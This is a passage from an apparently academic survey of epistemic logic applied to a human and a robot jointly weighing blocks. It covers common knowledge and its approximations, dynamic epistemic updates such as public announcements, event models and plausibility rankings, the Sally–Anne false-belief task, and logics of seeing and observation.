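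A designer can sometimes treat a fact as common knowledge when it isn't, provided nobody in the system will ever observe anything that contradicts the assumption. Halpern and Moses call such an assumption internally knowledge consistent. Suppose the human says "the pans are level" and the robot's speech recogniser takes up to half a second to process the words. The robot can treat the remark as common knowledge from the moment she made it, as long as neither of them does anything during that half second that would reveal the delay. Databases run a similar risk when a transaction reaches different sites at slightly different times, because their records briefly disagree.

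According to these answers, joint action does not require common knowledge in the strict sense. A designer can therefore assume that the human and the robot heard a remark together, but only if both did hear it. If the robot misses the remark and later asks for the result, the human finds out that the assumption was false.

### Almost common knowledge

If common knowledge is out of reach, even a very high order of knowledge may not be a good substitute. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes such a case. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* has two players, Lizzi and Joanna, who will play one of two games. Only Lizzi learns which game it is. Each player chooses A or B, and the payoffs satisfy L > M > 0.

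| Game | Both choose A | Both choose B | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A (probability 0.51) | M each | 0 each | 0 for choosing A, −L for choosing B |
| Game B (probability 0.49) | 0 each | M each | 0 for choosing A, −L for choosing B |

In game B, Lizzi's computer automatically emails Joanna's, and the two computers then confirm each other's messages until one fails to arrive. Each message fails with a small probability ε, say 0.01. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

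Lizzi chooses A if she knows that it is game A, because choosing A in that game never does worse than choosing B. Suppose Joanna's computer has sent nothing. Either it is game A, which has probability 0.51, or it is game B and Lizzi's message failed, which has probability 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049. Joanna is about 99% sure that it is game A and that Lizzi will choose A, so she chooses A too.

Now suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply. The probability that her message failed is 0.01, and the probability that it arrived but the reply failed is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Her message is therefore slightly more likely to have failed than the reply, and if it failed, Joanna will choose A. If Lizzi chose B, she would lose L more than half the time and win M less than half the time, so she chooses A even though she knows that it is game B. Joanna reasons in the same way if her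 computer has sent one message and received no reply, and the same argument applies for every number of messages.

The computers will send about a hundred messages on average before one fails. By then Lizzi and Joanna have very high-order mutual knowledge that the game is B, but they still both choose A and get nothing. According to *Faulty Communication*, this failure to coordinate on B persists when the timing of the messages is more realistic.

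### Small errors in what each sees

A human and a robot at a table can both look at the scale, so they don't depend only on messages. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that even looking at the same thing doesn't give people common knowledge, or anything close to it.

In his example, two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with another whose mast happens to be 300 cm tall. If the new mast is taller than the first and both players press their buttons, each wins $1,000. A player who presses alone, or when the new mast is not taller, loses $100.

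The mast is obviously taller than 100 cm. Suppose it looks exactly 300 cm tall to Roman. People's perception of height varies, and Lederman takes 3% as a realistic figure. So for all Roman knows, the mast looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew, it would look another 3% shorter to him, about 282 cm. Each step lowers the height by 3%, and after 37 steps it is 97 cm, which is less than the first mast. One more step goes from how tall the mast looks to how tall it is, so they do not have thirty-eighth-order knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

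The chain uses only what Roman and Columba each fail to know about the other, so it works even if both know their own minds perfectly, and the introspection principles of S5 don't block it. Lederman argues that a similar chain rules out common belief. A human eye and a robot's camera may well differ by more than two people's eyes do, so the argument seems to apply to a human and a robot as well.

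The chain needs every step to be small, however, and the weighing task may not provide such steps. The blocks weigh multiples of ten grams, so with a suitable scale the pans are either level or clearly tipped. If it is common knowledge that no position in between is possible, and that neither party's error is large enough to cross the gap, the chain cannot get from "level" to "tipped". This is a reason to give a robot signals that are hard to confuse, such as a light that is either on or off.

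Lederman could ask how the gap became common knowledge, because the parties must have learned of it by seeing or hearing something. He extends the chain to colour, shape and sound, until Roman could be a rock, for all he and Columba commonly know. Rocks know nothing, so the two would have no common knowledge at all. But Lederman admits that the extended chain requires them to share very detailed information about their perceptual errors, which people rarely do.

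Bozdag and Roy (2025) accept that iterated common knowledge fails in the sailboat case, even for ideal reasoners, but argue that the height of the mast is still public in David Lewis's sense, which concerns what people have reason to believe. Lederman had also argued against Lewis's account, on the grounds that ideal reasoners who meet Lewis's conditions would have iterated common knowledge too. If Bozdag and Roy are right that a fact can be public in Lewis's sense without being iterated common knowledge, a robot may record the result of a weighing as public without claiming that the human knows it at every order.

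Lederman argues that joint action doesn't need common knowledge. With these payoffs, Roman needs to be only a little over 9% confident that Columba will press her button for it to make sense to press his. He can get that confidence from experience, because people usually do their part when an outcome is clearly best for everyone and they have checked that they are looking at the same thing. Even common knowledge of the payoffs, the height of the mast and everyone's rationality wouldn't guarantee that anyone presses.

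This seems right about the game show, but it is less reassuring about a new robot, because people have a lifetime of experience with other people and very little with robots. A designer who relies on Lederman's answer can assume that the human will cooperate in familiar situations, but should give the human a chance to learn how the robot behaves before anything important depends on it.

### A shared situation

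Some philosophers think the sceptical argument goes wrong by trying to build common knowledge one order at a time. In *Three Views of Common Knowledge* (1988), Jon Barwise compared the infinite list, the fixed point and a view based on a shared environment, and argued that no two are equivalent. He thought the fixed point gives the best analysis of the concept, and that the shared environment helps to explain how people use common knowledge.

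The infinite list and the fixed point always agree in a Kripke model, but they can differ in the models used in van Benthem and Sarenac's *The Geometry of Knowledge*, where an agent knows φ if it has a piece of evidence that establishes φ. Someone might have separate evidence for each item on an infinite list without having any one piece that supports them all. A group has common knowledge when its members share a piece of evidence, which at the table could be the sight of the scale between them.

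*Common Knowledge and Experience in Social Space* defends a related view, on which common knowledge depends on the perceptual situation people are in rather than on how their mental states are nested. If the human and the robot both see the scale, it doesn't matter that one of them might have missed it. This contradicts the premise that common knowledge requires an event certain to reach both parties, since an event that does reach both is enough.

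The shared-situation view conflicts with Halpern and Moses's assumption that an agent's knowledge depends only on what it has observed so far. Suppose the human sees the scale and wrongly thinks that the robot has seen it too. Her observations could be the same as if the robot had seen it. On this view, she would have common knowledge if the robot had seen the scale but not if it hadn't, although she couldn't tell the two cases apart.

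That may be a good account of knowledge, but it doesn't help a designer much. A robot's program can respond only to what its sensors have recorded, so if it lifts the tray in one case, it will lift it in the other. The designer may say that the human and the robot have common knowledge when all goes well, but still has to work out how often something goes wrong.

Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, also rejects the infinite list. On her account, a group has common knowledge when its members are united in a single state of mind whose contents must be true, and symmetrical signals such as eye contact help bring this about. A person who looks into a robot's camera may not get the same kind of signal back. If Nagel is right, designers should make it as easy for the human to see what the robot is attending to as it is for the robot to track the human's gaze.

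### Confidence instead of certainty

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces certainty with a degree of confidence. An agent p-believes φ if it gives φ a probability of at least p. Common p-belief means that everyone p-believes φ, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes φ, and so on.

Common p-belief has a shortcut definition, as common knowledge does. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone p-believes that it has happened. A fact φ is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone p-believes φ.

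Suppose the human and the robot each see the scale with probability 0.95, independently, and each can tell whether it has seen the scale. Let F be the event that both see it. Before either looks, the probability of F is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.

Suppose F happens. The human knows that she saw the scale, so she is unsure only about the robot, and she gives F a probability of 0.95. By the same reasoning, the robot also gives F a probability of 0.95. So whenever F happens, both 0.95-believe it, which makes F 0.95-evident.

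The next order follows from this. The human gives F a probability of 0.95, and whenever F happens, both she and the robot 0.95-believe F. So she gives at least 0.95 to the proposition that both 0.95-believe F, and the robot does too. The same step works at every order, so F is common 0.95-belief.

Their confidence stays at 0.95 at every order because every order depends on the same event, the other party seeing the scale. It would shrink from 0.95 to 0.90 to 0.86 if each order depended on a further event that could go wrong. If seeing the scale also means reading it correctly, the result of the weighing is common 0.95-belief too.

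Whether their failures are independent makes little difference when both are this reliable. Even if the failures never coincide, both see the scale 90% of the time, so either one that has seen it can be about 94.7% confident (0.90/0.95) that the other has too. Reliability matters much more. If the robot sees the scale only 70% of the time, F is only common 0.7-belief.

Common p-belief also explains what goes wrong in the electronic mail game. A player who gets no reply to their last message thinks it slightly less than 50% likely that the message arrived. So the players never have common p-belief that the game is B when p is one half or more. If the exchange had to stop after Lizzi's first message, she could be 99% confident that Joanna had received it, and both could choose B as long as L was less than 99 times M. A robot that asks for confirmation of every confirmation may therefore coordinate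 worse than one that stops after the first message.

On this answer, joint action requires only enough confidence that the other agent will act, not common knowledge. Suppose that lifting the tray together has utility M, lifting it alone has utility −L, and leaving it on the table has utility 0. If each agent lifts whenever it sees the signal, and is then 95% confident that the other has seen it too, lifting is worthwhile as long as L is less than 19M. A designer might accept a 5% chance of lifting alone for a tray of blocks but not for a pan of boiling water.

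The robot must also allow for cases where F fails. In 4.75% of cases, the human sees the scale and the robot doesn't. She is still 95% confident that both of them saw it, but the robot knows that it didn't. Only the robot can correct her mistake, so it should tell her.

Lederman objects that the theorems used to show that common p-belief matters assume common certainty about other things, such as the payoffs and the players' rationality. His sailboat argument, if it works, also shows that common certainty is rare. The calculation for the scale has the same weakness, because it assumes that both parties accept the figure of 0.95, that each knows the other accepts it, and so on.

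This is a serious objection if common p-belief is meant to describe what people have in mind. It matters less to a designer, who can check the figure by counting how often the human has seen the scale when the robot has. If she has seen it only 80% of the time, the robot should be 80% confident, and should announce the result before any action that needs more confidence.

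## How an event changes what each party knows

A Kripke model describes a single moment. When someone speaks, looks or lifts a block, the robot needs a new model, and dynamic epistemic logic provides rules for computing it from the old one. The designer then has to describe only the starting situation and the events, not who believes what after each event.

### Public announcements

The simplest event is a public announcement, in which someone openly communicates a truth to everyone. Plaza (1989), in *Logics of public communications*, models it by deleting the worlds where the announced sentence is false. The remaining worlds keep their facts and the links between them. If M|φ is the model that remains after the announcement of φ, the formula [!φ]ψ ("after the announcement of φ, ψ is true") has this rule:

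[!φ]ψ is true at w in M if and only if φ is false at w, or ψ is true at w in M|φ.

The formula holds automatically where φ is false, because nobody could truthfully announce φ there.

In the blocked-camera model, the scale balances at the actual world w1, but the robot cannot rule out w2, where it tips. The human says "it balances", which deletes w2. The robot's relation now leads from w1 only to w1, so K_r b is true there. No path from w1 reaches a world where the scale tips, so C b is also true. So [!b]K_r b and [!b]C b were true at w1 before she spoke.

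In a recorded session of the Weights Task, one participant says of the scale, "It seems pretty balanced". Pustejovsky and Zhu (2025), in *Lexical Event Models for Multimodal Dialogues*, treat this remark as a public announcement of b that presupposes the speaker's own belief in b. Plaza accounts for what the speaker knows by having an honest statement of φ by agent i delete every world where K_i φ is false.

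The difference matters if the robot is unsure whether the human looked at the scale. That model had four worlds, including w3, where the scale balances but she did not look. If a lamp that both can see lights up to show that the scale balances, w1 and w3 remain, and the robot still cannot tell whether she had looked. If she says herself that the scale balances, this also rules out w3, where she does not know b, so the robot learns that she had looked as well as that the scale balances.

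Herzig (2018), in *Dynamic epistemic logics*, objects that these logics do not properly represent the speaker or her intentions. Plaza's K_i represents what the speaker knows but not why she spoke. Someone who says "It balances" could be answering a question or suggesting moving on to the next block, but the update is the same in both cases.

### Working out the effect in advance

A robot deciding whether to speak needs to know what the human would know afterwards. It can build the smaller model and check, or it can turn the question into one about the present model. Reduction axioms do the second job. The axiom for knowledge is:

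[!φ]K_a ψ ↔ (φ → K_a [!φ]ψ)

To derive it, take any world w. If φ is false at w, both sides are true automatically. If φ is true at w, the argument goes as follows:

- The left side holds if and only if ψ is true in M|φ at every world to which R_a links w there.
- Those are the worlds to which R_a links w in M, minus the ones where φ is false.
- So the left side holds if and only if, at every world v to which R_a links w in M, either φ is false or ψ is true in M|φ.
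- That is exactly the condition for [!φ]ψ to be true at v. The left side therefore holds if and only if K_a [!φ]ψ is true at w, which is what the right side requires when φ is true.

For a basic fact p the axiom is [!φ]p ↔ (φ → p), since an announcement does not change basic facts. Together the two axioms turn [!b]K_r b into b → K_r(b → b), which is always true. Announcing a basic fact therefore always makes it known.

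According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), repeated use of reduction axioms removes every announcement from a formula, but the method fails once the language includes common knowledge. Some statements about what an announcement would make common knowledge cannot be expressed without announcements. A robot can still check these statements by building the smaller model that the announcement would leave and searching it.

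### A true announcement that becomes false

Suppose the human tells the robot, "It balances, and you don't know it," which we write as b ∧ ¬K_r b. This is true at w1, where the scale balances and the robot cannot rule out w2, and false at w2, where the scale tips. The announcement therefore deletes w2 and leaves only w1, so the robot now knows b. The sentence was true when the human said it, but saying it made it false, because its second half denies that the robot knows b. Logicians call sentences of this form Moore sentences.

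A statement can become false when someone makes it, even if it doesn't directly mention the scale's position. Plaza gives a model with three worlds that fits this scene. The human can see only a lamp that lights when the scale balances. The robot cannot see the lamp, and its blurred camera can detect a steep tip but cannot tell a slight tip from a level beam. Each knows what the other can detect. The lamp is on, and the human says, "I know that you can't tell whether it balances." She could not have honestly said this if the lamp had been off, because the scale might then have been tipped steeply, which the robot would have seen. The robot therefore concludes that the scale balances, which makes her statement false.

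A program that copies every accepted statement into a list of shared facts would wrongly store both of these sentences. It should instead update the model and read the shared facts from that. Statements of basic facts are safe to copy, because they stay true when someone announces them and become common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this safe class to include any sentence built from basic facts and their negations using "and", "or" and knowledge operators. Statements about what someone does *not* know can be unsafe to copy, because announcing them can make them false.

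### Event models and product update

Public announcements cannot model a glance that only one party notices. Baltag, Moss and Solecki's *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* handles such cases by representing events with the same kind of structure as situations. An agent may be unable to tell which event has just happened, in the same way that it may be unable to tell which world is actual.

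An event model has four parts:

- E is a finite, non-empty set of events that may have happened.
- Q_a is a relation between events, one for each agent a. It links e to f when agent a, if e happens, cannot rule out that f happened.
- pre(e), the precondition of e, is a formula that must be true for e to happen.
- post(e), the postcondition of e, lists the basic facts that e makes true or false.

Baltag and colleagues left out postconditions for simplicity, so their events change only what agents know or believe. *Seeing is Believing* (Bolander, 2014) includes them, so an event can also move a block.

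Product update combines a Kripke model with an event model:

1. Pair each world w with each event e whose precondition is true at w. These pairs are the new worlds.
2. Give (w, e) the basic facts of w, changed as the postcondition of e requires.
3. For each agent a, link (w, e) to (v, f) if and only if R_a links w to v and Q_a links e to f.

The new actual world is the pair of the old actual world and the event that happened. The rule for links assumes that an agent's uncertainty about the situation is independent of its uncertainty about the event, except where a precondition rules out a combination. A public announcement of φ is the special case with a single event that has precondition φ and that every agent recognises.

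### Three ways to watch a scale settle

The human and the robot have put a block on each pan of a balance scale, and the beam is still swinging. Let b mean that the two loads balance. This is already true, but neither party knows it yet. The starting model has two worlds: v1, the actual world, where b is true, and v2, where b is false. Each agent's accessibility relation links each world to itself and to the other. The beam then comes to rest level. What the human and the robot know afterwards depends on who was watching.

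**Both agents see it.** There are two possible events, *level* with precondition b and *tipped* with precondition ¬b. Neither changes any basic facts. Both agents can tell the events apart, so Q_h and Q_r link each event only to itself.

Of the four pairs, (v1, tipped) and (v2, level) fail the preconditions. That leaves (v1, level), which is actual, and (v2, tipped). The old relations link v1 to v2, but neither Q_h nor Q_r links *level* to *tipped*, so each new world is linked only to itself for both agents, and b is common knowledge at (v1, level). A public announcement of b would have had the same result.

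**The human sees which way the beam settles, and the robot sees only that she is looking.** The events, preconditions and surviving pairs are the same as before, and Q_h is unchanged. Q_r now links each event to itself and to the other, because the robot cannot see which way the beam settled.

The human still has no link between the new worlds. The robot has links in both directions, since R_r links v1 and v2 and Q_r links *level* and *tipped*. The product update has produced the blocked-camera model, with (v1, level) as w1 and (v2, tipped) as w2. Previously, the designer had to write this model down directly.

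**The human sees it, but the robot looks away and thinks nothing has happened.** This time the events are *level*, with precondition b, and *nothing*, with a precondition that is always true. Q_h links each event to itself. Q_r links *level* only to *nothing*, and *nothing* to itself. The pair (v2, level) fails the precondition, so three worlds remain.

| World | Scale | Worlds h considers possible | Worlds r considers possible |
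|---|---|---|---|
| (v1, level) (actual) | balances | (v1, level) | (v1, nothing), (v2, nothing) |
| (v1, nothing) | balances | (v1, nothing), (v2, nothing) | (v1, nothing), (v2, nothing) |
| (v2, nothing) | tips | (v1, nothing), (v2, nothing) | (v1, nothing), (v2, nothing) |

The robot's relation does not link the actual world to itself, so it represents belief and not knowledge. At (v1, level):

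- B_h b is true. The human has seen the scale balance.
- B_r b and B_r ¬b are both false. The robot has no opinion about the scale, as before.
- B_r ¬(B_h b ∨ B_h ¬b) is true. The robot believes that she has no opinion either, which is wrong.
- She believes that the robot believes this, which is right.

Only the human can notice the misunderstanding, so the robot will keep waiting for a result that she already has. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* uses "inertia" for the principle that an agent who was not paying attention believes nothing happened.

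Combining these patterns gives more complicated models, such as the six-world model in which the robot cannot tell whether the human noticed the removal of the box. It comes from updating the two-world blocked-camera model with five possible events. In four of them the box is removed, and these differ in whether the robot then sees a level or a tipped scale and in whether the human notices the removal. In the fifth, nothing happens. Two worlds and five events make ten pairs, and the events' preconditions rule out four, leaving six worlds.

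### Sally and Anne

Bolander uses product updates to derive Sally's false belief about the marble in the Sally–Anne task. He aims to give machines a way to reason about such cases and makes no claim about how people do it.

Let t mean that the marble is in the basket, x that it is in the box, and p that Sally is in the room. Every event has a precondition that is always true.

| Step | What the event changes | Facts true in the actual world afterwards | Facts true in the other world |
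|---|---|---|---|
| Start: Sally holds the marble | | p | |
| Sally puts it in the basket | t becomes true | p, t | |
| Sally leaves | p becomes false | t | |
| Anne moves it to the box | t becomes false, x becomes true | x | t |
| Sally returns | p becomes true | p, x | p, t |

Until Sally leaves, both agents see everything and the model has one world. Modelling Anne's move takes two events: *move*, which makes t false and x true, and *nothing*, which changes neither. Anne's relation links each event to itself, while Sally's links both to *nothing*. The update pairs the old world with each event, giving two new worlds. In the actual world, which comes from *move*, the marble is in the box. From there, Anne's relation leads only back to the same world, and Sally's leads only to the other, where the marble is still in the basket.

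Sally's return adds p to both worlds and changes no links. At the end ¬t ∧ B_S t is true, so a machine that computes this model will answer "in the basket" when asked where Sally believes the marble is. Dissing and Bolander's robot passes a fairly general class of false-belief tasks by reasoning in this logic.

Bolander is not satisfied with this derivation. He sets two requirements for a good formalisation. *Robustness* means handling as many false-belief tasks as possible, with no strict limit on the order of belief. *Faithfulness* means that each action in the story should correspond naturally to an action in the formalism, and that finding the corresponding action should not take ingenuity.

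The derivation fails on faithfulness. If Sally never leaves the room, the remaining steps should have the same event models as before, but applying them produces the same final model, in which Sally still believes that the marble is in the basket even though she watched Anne move it. The mistake is in the event model for Anne's move, which assumes that Sally is absent. The modeller had already worked out that she would miss the move, which was a large part of what the machine was supposed to infer.

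Writing event models by hand is difficult even for experts. Baltag and colleagues modelled a case in which one child openly suspects two others of having exchanged information. They report that their model was the last of several versions, and that one of their first intuitions was wrong about who would know what.

Bolander solves this by attaching a condition to each link in the event model. Sally's link from *move* leads back to *move* if she can see Anne, and to *nothing* if she cannot. The product update checks the condition at the world where the event takes place. The Kripke model now includes who sees whom, so the same event model works whether or not Sally stays.

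He then needs only two general kinds of action. In do(i, φ), agent i makes φ true. Agent i and everyone who sees i recognise the action, and everyone else believes that nothing has happened. In oc(φ), the facts about who sees whom change. The agents whose own view changes recognise this, and so does anyone who sees one of them. The whole Sally–Anne story becomes four actions:

1. do(Sally, t)
2. oc(neither sees the other)
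3. do(Anne, ¬t ∧ x)
4. oc(each sees the other)

### A second-order false belief

The same two kinds of action can model a harder story. John puts some chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. Without Mary noticing, he then watches through the window as she moves it to a box. The question is where Mary believes that John believes the chocolate is.

After John leaves, the model has one world, in which the chocolate is in the drawer and neither sees the other. When he starts looking through the window, he recognises the change but Mary does not, because she cannot see him. The model then has two worlds, the actual one where he sees her and another where he does not. Mary's relation leads only to the second.

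Mary's move then pairs both worlds with *move* and *nothing*. No path from the actual world reaches the pair in which John is watching and nothing happens, so it can be ignored. The other three pairs are these:

| World | Chocolate | Does John see Mary? | World John considers possible | World Mary considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 (actual) | box | yes | c1 | c2 |
| c2 | box | no | c3 | c2 |
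| c3 | drawer | no | c3 | c3 |

In c1, John sees Mary, so he recognises the move and his relation leads back to c1. In c2, he does not see her, so he thinks nothing has happened and his relation leads to c3, where the chocolate is in the drawer. Mary's relation leads from c1 to c2, so she believes that John believes the chocolate is in the drawer. Because John's relation leads from c1 to itself, he has the third-order belief that Mary believes that he believes it is in the drawer.

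The human who glanced back through the doorway as the robot lifted a block was in John's position. The robot's model contains only c2 and c3, so it cannot represent that she saw.

Bolander proves that no ordinary event model with two events can produce this result from Mary's move. The smallest one needs three events, and its structure already matches the final model's, so whoever writes it must solve the puzzle first. This is a strong argument for using conditional links in a robot, which has to apply the same description of "lifts a block" regardless of who is looking. When there are many agents, conditional links also keep event models much smaller.

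Bolander accepts that turning the story into do and oc actions is not fully automatic. Pustejovsky and Zhu propose building event models from the meanings of verbs. "Put", for example, describes a change from an object not being in a place to being there.

### When an agent has ruled out the truth

Sally is back in the room and still falsely believes that the marble is in the basket. Suppose she now opens the box in front of Anne and finds the marble. This works like a public announcement of x, so it deletes the world where the marble is in the basket. That was the only world Sally considered possible, so her relation no longer links the actual world to any world. B_S φ is true when φ holds in every world Sally considers possible, and since there are now none, it is true for every φ. In the model, Sally therefore believes both that the marble is in the box and that it is in the basket.

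No later event can repair this. Product update links (w, e) to (v, f) only if the old model already linked w to v, so it can never restore a possibility that an agent has dropped. Ordinary product update can represent Anne making Sally's belief true by putting the marble back in the basket before Sally opens the box, but it cannot revise that belief to fit what Sally discovers.

An agent can run into this problem without having any false belief about the physical world. The robot that looked away while the scale settled had no opinion about whether it balanced, and its only mistake was to think that the human had none either. When she says, "It balances," Plaza's treatment of honest speakers deletes every world where she does not know b, including both worlds the robot considered possible. This leaves the robot with no possible worlds, so its beliefs are useless even though she told it exactly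 what it needed to know.

Baltag and colleagues noted the problem in their original paper. In their example, a child sleeps while two others exchange information, and a later announcement leaves her with no possible worlds. They call this an anomaly and take it as a reason to study events that outsiders suspect. If the robot had suspected that the scale might have settled while it looked away, the human's remark would have left it with a possible world. But then the robot would not have believed that nothing had happened, and people often believe this about events they missed.

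Herzig points out that the update violates principle D, which requires consistent beliefs. Some logicians avoid the conflict by using a weaker logic that allows inconsistent beliefs. Herzig replies that even if real agents sometimes have inconsistent beliefs, they try to restore consistency by revising them. The weaker logic would not help a robot, because a planner that can derive every sentence about a person's beliefs has no basis for choosing one action over another.

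### Ranking the possibilities

Plausibility models keep the unlikely worlds and rank them. In the version by Baltag and Smets that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents, each agent has a set of worlds that are compatible with its information, ordered from most to least plausible. The agent can compare any two worlds in the set, and ties are allowed. Three attitudes follow from the ordering:

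- The agent *knows* φ if φ is true at every world in the set.
- The agent *believes* φ if φ is true at the most plausible worlds in the set.
- The agent *believes φ conditional on ψ* if φ is true at the most plausible of the worlds where ψ is true.

No further information could overturn knowledge in this sense. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers most plausible, so it can be wrong if it ranks the actual world lower without ruling it out.

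Event models can also rank events by plausibility. After an event, an agent compares two new worlds by the plausibility of their events, and uses the old ranking of the worlds only if the events are equally plausible. The encyclopedia calls this rule action-priority update, because the latest event takes priority over earlier opinions.

The robot that looked away can now recover. It considers both *nothing* and *level* possible, but finds *nothing* more plausible. The human can tell the two events apart. The same three worlds survive as before. The robot ranks (v1, nothing) and (v2, nothing) equally at the top and (v1, level) below them. It still believes that the human does not know whether the scale balances, because that is true in both top worlds.

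When she says, "It balances", the announcement deletes both top worlds. The robot falls back on (v1, level), where the scale balances and she has seen it. Its beliefs about the scale and about her are now correct. Sally corrects her false belief in the same way if, while she is out of the room, she considers *move* possible but less plausible than *nothing*.

A softer kind of announcement deletes no worlds. The listener ranks every world where φ is true above every world where it is false, and otherwise keeps the old order. This suits a robot whose speech recogniser makes mistakes. If it hears "it balances", it comes to believe b but keeps the worlds where the scale tips. If it then sees the scale tip, it can delete the worlds where b is true and still have worlds left. Bolander also expects plausibility models to handle false-belief tasks in which a character says something untrue, which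 his two kinds of action cannot handle.

Herzig doubts that this solves the problem. Central to Baltag and Smets's account is "safe" belief, which no true information would overturn. One objection is that it is unclear how an agent could ever tell which of its beliefs are safe. An agent cannot tell this from its own ranking, but a robot can act on ordinary and conditional beliefs without knowing which are safe. Herzig also notes that repeated revisions make the models more and more complex.

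His more serious objection is that it is often unclear where the ranking comes from. A designer can supply one for the robot's own beliefs, for example by ranking "nothing happened" above "something happened that I missed", or by using a record of how reliable each sensor has been. The human's ranking is harder to find. Suppose she returns to a scale that balanced when she left and sees that it has tipped. She may conclude that the robot took a block off, or that she misread the scale the first time. The robot needs to tell her about the block only if she concludes that she misread the scale, and nothing she did before leaving the room shows which conclusion she will draw.

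## Seeing, attending and seeing together

In the event models for the scale, what each party believed afterwards depended on who had been watching. With Bolander's conditional links, this is determined by facts in the Kripke model about who sees whom. A robot has to work out those facts from where people are, which way they face and what they are paying attention to. It also has to know what it can infer from "she sees it", because a person can see a scale without seeing that it balances.

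### Objects, facts and answers

A person can see an object, see that something is so, or see whether it is so. The purple block weighs thirty grams, so anyone who looks at it sees a thirty-gram block, but someone who does not know its weight does not see *that* it weighs thirty grams. To see that the scale balances, a person has to recognise the fact as well as see the object. A robot that can see a person reading the pans, but cannot see the pans itself, can conclude that the person sees *whether* the scale balances, even though the robot does not know if it does.

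VoxWorld, a platform on which people work with an avatar in a simulated 3D scene, covers the first two cases. *Situated Meaning in Multimodal Dialogue* (Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy, 2020) has one formula for "agent a perceives that φ" and another for "agent a perceives that there is an x". Zhu and colleagues, who build on VoxWorld, use a single operator, S_a, which has its own relation between worlds, like K_a and B_a. They treat seeing an object as seeing that it exists in the situation, so both kinds of report have the form S_a φ. Seeing whether φ is then S_a φ ∨ S_a ¬φ.

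Modelling seeing an object as seeing that it exists leaves out some cases of seeing. A person can have a block in plain view and mistake it for part of the scale. She then sees the block in the ordinary sense without seeing that there is a block.

### Is seeing believing?

Two axioms connect S_a to the rest of the logic:

- S_a φ → φ. What an agent sees to be so is so. This is principle T, applied to seeing, and it makes perception veridical.
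- S_a φ → B_a φ. An agent believes what it sees to be so. Zhu and colleagues call this "Seeing is Believing".

Both work well in VoxWorld because a game engine draws the scene and tracks the position and orientation of every virtual object. The avatar, Diana, therefore cannot be wrong about where a virtual block is, but it can misunderstand the user. In one of Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy's dialogues, the user points to an area with a yellow block and a white one, Diana picks up the yellow block, and the user has to say he meant the white one.

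A camera pointed at a real table can also give false readings of the blocks, and a person can misperceive them. Suppose the human looks at the scale from a low angle, where a slight tip looks level. She believes b, that the scale balances, but b is false. By the first axiom she does not see that b, so the second axiom does not apply. Both axioms hold here, but they don't explain her belief, and a robot that derives her beliefs only from what she sees will not record it.

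The robot would make a worse mistake if it assumed that anyone looking at the scale sees whichever of b and ¬b is true. It has a better view than she does and sees the scale tip, so it would conclude that she sees ¬b (S_h ¬b) and therefore believes it (B_h ¬b). She doesn't believe it, but the robot would not warn her because it thinks she does.

A misclassified block causes a different failure. Suppose the group has already established that the red and blue blocks weigh the same. Someone puts the red block on one pan and the green block on the other, and the robot's classifier labels the green block "blue". An outside observer can say that the robot does not see the blue block on the pan, because it isn't there. But the robot has only the classifier's output, and if its program treats that output as something it sees, the first axiom implies that the label is true. When the scale tips, the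 robot deletes every world it had, because blocks of equal weight on opposite pans would balance in all of them. It is then in the same state as Sally when she opened the box. If it recovers, it may still believe that the human, who is looking at the same pan, sees a blue block there.

Veridicality is therefore a reasonable account of what the verb "see" means, but a bad rule for handling a sensor's output. Zhu and colleagues use S_a only for direct perception of objects and events, and treat what people see about the weights as fallible evidence. That division would help with the low viewing angle but not with the green block, because there the robot is mistaken about which object it sees.

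### Logics of who can see what

"Seeing whether" is easier to program than "seeing that", because the robot need not know whether the fact is true. Several logics start from "seeing whether". The modeller lists the basic facts whose truth value each agent observes, and this list determines the links between worlds. Agent a cannot tell two worlds apart if they agree on everything a observes.

Let O_a p mean "a sees whether p". (Logicians usually write this with an S as well, which would be confusing next to S_a.) In the blocked-camera scene, O_h b is true and O_r b is false. The two worlds differ only in b, so these two facts are enough to build the whole model, in which only the human can tell the worlds apart.

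Herzig's *Knowledge and action* sets out some strange consequences of the simplest logics of this kind. Who observes what is the same in every world, so it is common knowledge. These logics therefore cannot model a robot that is unsure whether the human looked up from her laptop. Knowledge also distributes over "or", meaning that an agent knows "p or q" only if it knows p or knows q. An agent considers every combination of the facts it does not observe possible, so if it observes neither p nor q, it cannot rule out a world where both are false.

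Suppose the human says, "Either the green block or the purple one weighs twenty grams." The robot should learn that one of them does without learning which, but a list of observed facts cannot represent this knowledge. Herzig's example is the muddy children puzzle, in which each child sees the mud on the others' foreheads but not on their own. The logic has no way to represent communication, so it can model the start of the puzzle, when the children have only observed each other, but not what they know after their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy.

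*A poor man's epistemic logic based on propositional assignment and higher-order observation* (Herzig, Lorini and Maffre, 2015) removes the first problem by letting agents observe what other agents observe. O_r O_h b means that the robot sees whether the human sees whether the scale balances. Such atoms can be true in one world and false in another, like any other fact. In the laptop case, O_h b is true while O_r b and O_r O_h b are false. The worlds now vary in b and in O_h b, which gives the four-world model that the designer previously had to write by hand. Actions can change the observation atoms as well as the physical facts, so removing the box from the camera makes O_r b true.

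The introspection principles no longer hold automatically. Suppose that O_h b is true but O_h O_h b is false, so the human observes the scale without observing that she does. She cannot rule out a world where the scale balances and she is not observing it. In that world, she could not rule out another where the scale tips. She therefore knows b without knowing that she knows it. This cannot happen if O_h O_h p is true for every p, including observation atoms, because she then observes the same things in every world she cannot rule out.

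The problem with "or" needs a different remedy. *Possible worlds semantics based on observation and communication* (Herzig, Lorini and Maffre, 2018) proposes solutions to both problems.

### Knowledge from lines of sight

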